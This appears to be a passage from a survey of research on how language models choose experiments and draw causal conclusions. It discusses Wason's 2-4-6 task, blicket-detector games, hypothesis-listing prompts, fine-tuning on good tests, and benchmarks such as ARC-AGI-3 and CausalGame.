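*Failing to Falsify* looked at how models choose tests, using an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, which they had to find by proposing other triples. The rule was "increasing numbers". Somebody who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, which is consistent with both rules. Proposing 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, but that refutes the guess. In Wason's study, the 6 of 29 people who found the rule at their first attempt had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their guess for each one that fitted it. For the others, the ratio was 0.24.

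In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 45 turns to find such rules. They also tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. One asks for a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. The other asks the player to describe both the hidden rule and its complement. The averages below separate models that wrote out long reasoning before answering from those that answered directly.

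| Prompt | Success of six reasoning models | Success of five models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42% | 19% |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Describe both rules | 57% | 13% |

The prompts helped the reasoning models, but the results for the others were mixed. Reasoning by itself raised success without improving the choice of tests. With the plain prompt, turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its success rate from 33% to 41% but lowered its ratio of contradicting to fitting triples from 0.50 to 0.14, so the model was apparently making better use of its test results.

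*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* found the same imbalance in a different task. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time, and the player presses buttons between 2 and 15 times before naming the special one. A red light raises the probability that a button is the special one from 25% to 37.5%, and a green light lowers it to about 6%. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, split each player's shortfall into two parts:

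sampling loss = success of an optimal player − success of a perfect reasoner given the player's presses

inference loss = success of a perfect reasoner given the player's presses − the player's actual success

An optimal player succeeds in 67.8% of games, while people and the best models succeed in about 61%. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the inference loss by 10.9 percentage points but the sampling loss, which comes from the choice of buttons, by only 3.0. Several reasoning models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model had a larger sampling loss than people did. No button affects any other, so the task does not test whether a player can work out causal structure. The inference loss also combines errors in drawing a conclusion with errors in acting on it.

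The best strategy differs between the two tasks. In the button game, it is always best to press the available button that seems most likely to be special, because a green light would be strong evidence that it is not. In Wason's task, the typical mistake is to keep proposing triples that fit the current guess, which works poorly because his rule was broader than most guesses. If the rule were instead narrower than the guess, say "going up by two" when the guess was "increasing numbers", the triple 1, 5, 9 would fit the guess and refute it. Telling models to look for counterexamples is therefore a useful correction when they rarely do so, but it is not a general method for choosing experiments.

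### When the evidence is already there

To test conclusions separately, researchers can give every player the same evidence. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, rewrote an experiment on children and adults as text. The player first sees some objects tested on a machine, with results that suggest an OR rule, an AND rule or neither. Three new objects then go on the same machine:

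| Objects on the machine | Light |
|---|---|
| A | off, every time |
| B | off |
| A and C | on |
| A, B and C | on |

C is the only blicket if the rule is OR, but A and C are both blickets if the rule is AND. Testing C alone would show which rule applies, but the player cannot do this and has to rely on the earlier demonstrations. In the psychological studies, young children readily accepted an AND rule when the demonstrations supported it, while adults tended to assume OR. The models' answers resembled those of adults. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this tendency from text written by adults.

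The preference for OR also affected how models explored. The researchers measured how quickly each model eliminated hypotheses and compared it with an agent that acted at random, to account for the difference in difficulty between AND and OR rules. Even with this adjustment, the best models explored less efficiently under AND rules. The bias appeared across model families and sizes, and general prompts to plan, reflect or reason step by step did not remove it. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5's success in 22 of 24 games suggests that newer models have less trouble with small AND problems.

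### Listing hypotheses, and training on good tests

GX-Chen and colleagues got better results with a more specific intervention. They had GPT-4o write down many hypotheses before it started, then discarded the duplicates and gave the rest equal weight. They told the model to choose actions that would eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, and updated the list after each result. In a game with eight objects, which allows 512 combinations of blickets and rules, the model explored better and answered more questions correctly when it started with more hypotheses. With enough hypotheses, it did as well under the AND rule as under the OR rule.

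The list offsets the model's preference because AND rules and OR rules count equally once they are on it. The method still depends on the model to come up with the right kind of hypothesis. The list helps the model decide what to test next, whereas the explanations in Chinchilla's prompt stated conclusions from tests already done.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried the "opposites" prompt on blickets, with up to eight objects and a third possible rule, exclusive-or. The average success rate of five reasoning models rose from 52% to 62%, and that of Qwen3-32B rose from 57% to 86%. Models without reasoning gained much less, and some did worse. A game counted as a success if any guess was correct, so a model could succeed without settling on the right answer.

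The researchers then fine-tuned two Qwen3 models to imitate the tests and reasoning that the same models had produced with the prompt. On the number game, the trained models did about as well without the prompt as the original models had done with it. They also improved on blickets, which had not been part of the training, though less than when they received the prompt directly. With up to five retries, the smaller model also solved more competition mathematics problems, and its final accuracy on one set rose from 33% to 60%. Changes in the larger model's scores were not statistically significant. The training resembles fine-tuning on reasons for behaviour, except that the reasons concern which experiment to run.

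This training is imitation, whereas the agents with the magic wand learned from trial and reward. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) trains a model to propose interventions on a causal system. It uses direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from comparisons between interventions, making preferred ones more likely and rejected ones less likely. The prompt summarises what the model has learned so far, including the structure of the graph, the remaining error for each variable and the latest interventions. The paper's rationale is that a pretrained model should make sensible proposals because scientific text has taught it how variables in real systems tend to be related.

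Another approach has a separate program draw the conclusion. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), the language model answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether setting one variable changes another. The program uses the answers to update the probability of each candidate causal graph. This protects the conclusion from the model's bias towards certain rules, but not from wrong answers about the effects of interventions.

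### Rules that nobody has listed

In the usual blicket game, a model can succeed by choosing between an AND rule and an OR rule. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) changed the machine's rule partway through, so the player had to notice that an established conclusion no longer held. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own with two versions that had extra software. In one, the software led the model through four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer. The other added monitors, which used a second model to check for signs that the usual rules were inadequate.

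In 1,085 trials across all conditions, the stages accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy after the rule changed. The monitors helped mainly by detecting the change and keeping the model from committing too early to the old rule. But the designers had anticipated the change. One monitor checked whether a rule had worked for a while and then stopped, and if so, alerted the model that the rule seemed to have changed. Other monitors checked for machines that depended on the order of the objects or worked only some of the time, but the software gave no reliable benefit on those machines. Most of the researchers work for a company, Amigo AI, and the paper was still under review in April 2026.

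ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the player no instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent must explore, infer the goal, model how the environment works and plan its actions. The puzzles avoid language and specialised knowledge. In an early version, described in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), each game had eight to ten levels, and each level introduced new mechanics.

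People can solve all the environments, but as of March 2026, frontier AI systems scored below 1%.

The score depends on whether the agent succeeds and on how many actions it takes compared with people, so an agent cannot get full marks by trying everything. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents this as a way to compare how efficiently people and machines learn.

An agent can lose points on ARC-AGI-3 by exploring badly, by misreading what it saw, or by planning badly once it knows the rules, and the benchmark does not measure these three abilities separately. Blicket studies of language models do not test whether the models can act on what they have learned, because the models only answer questions about the machine at the end. Some studies with children do test this by also asking them to make the machine go or stop.

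A high score on ARC-AGI-3 also does not show that an agent can handle confounding. A player who acts and sees the screen change has interventional data from the start, and seldom has to ask whether some hidden factor caused both the action and the change. Scientists often work with less direct evidence. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that existing benchmarks for AI scientists do not explicitly include selection bias, measurement error or hidden confounders. They designed games to test whether language-model agents can recognise such problems.
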